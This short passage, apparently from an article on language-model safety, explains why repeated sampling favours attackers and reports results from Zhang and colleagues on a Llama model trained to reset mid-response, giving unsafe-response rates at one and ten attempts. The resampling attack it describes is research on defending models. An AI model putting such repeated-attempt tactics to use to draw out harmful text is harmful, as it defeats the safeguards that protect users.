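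Repeated attempts make mistakes less of a problem but harmful text more of one. With ten attempts at a sum, a checker can pick out a correct answer even if the other nine are wrong, whereas an attacker needs only one harmful response. When Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, the Llama model trained to reset gave an unsafe final response to 2.8% of harmful prompts in a single attempt. With ten attempts per prompt, it gave at least one unsafe response to 16% of the prompts, compared with 66% for the model without resets.
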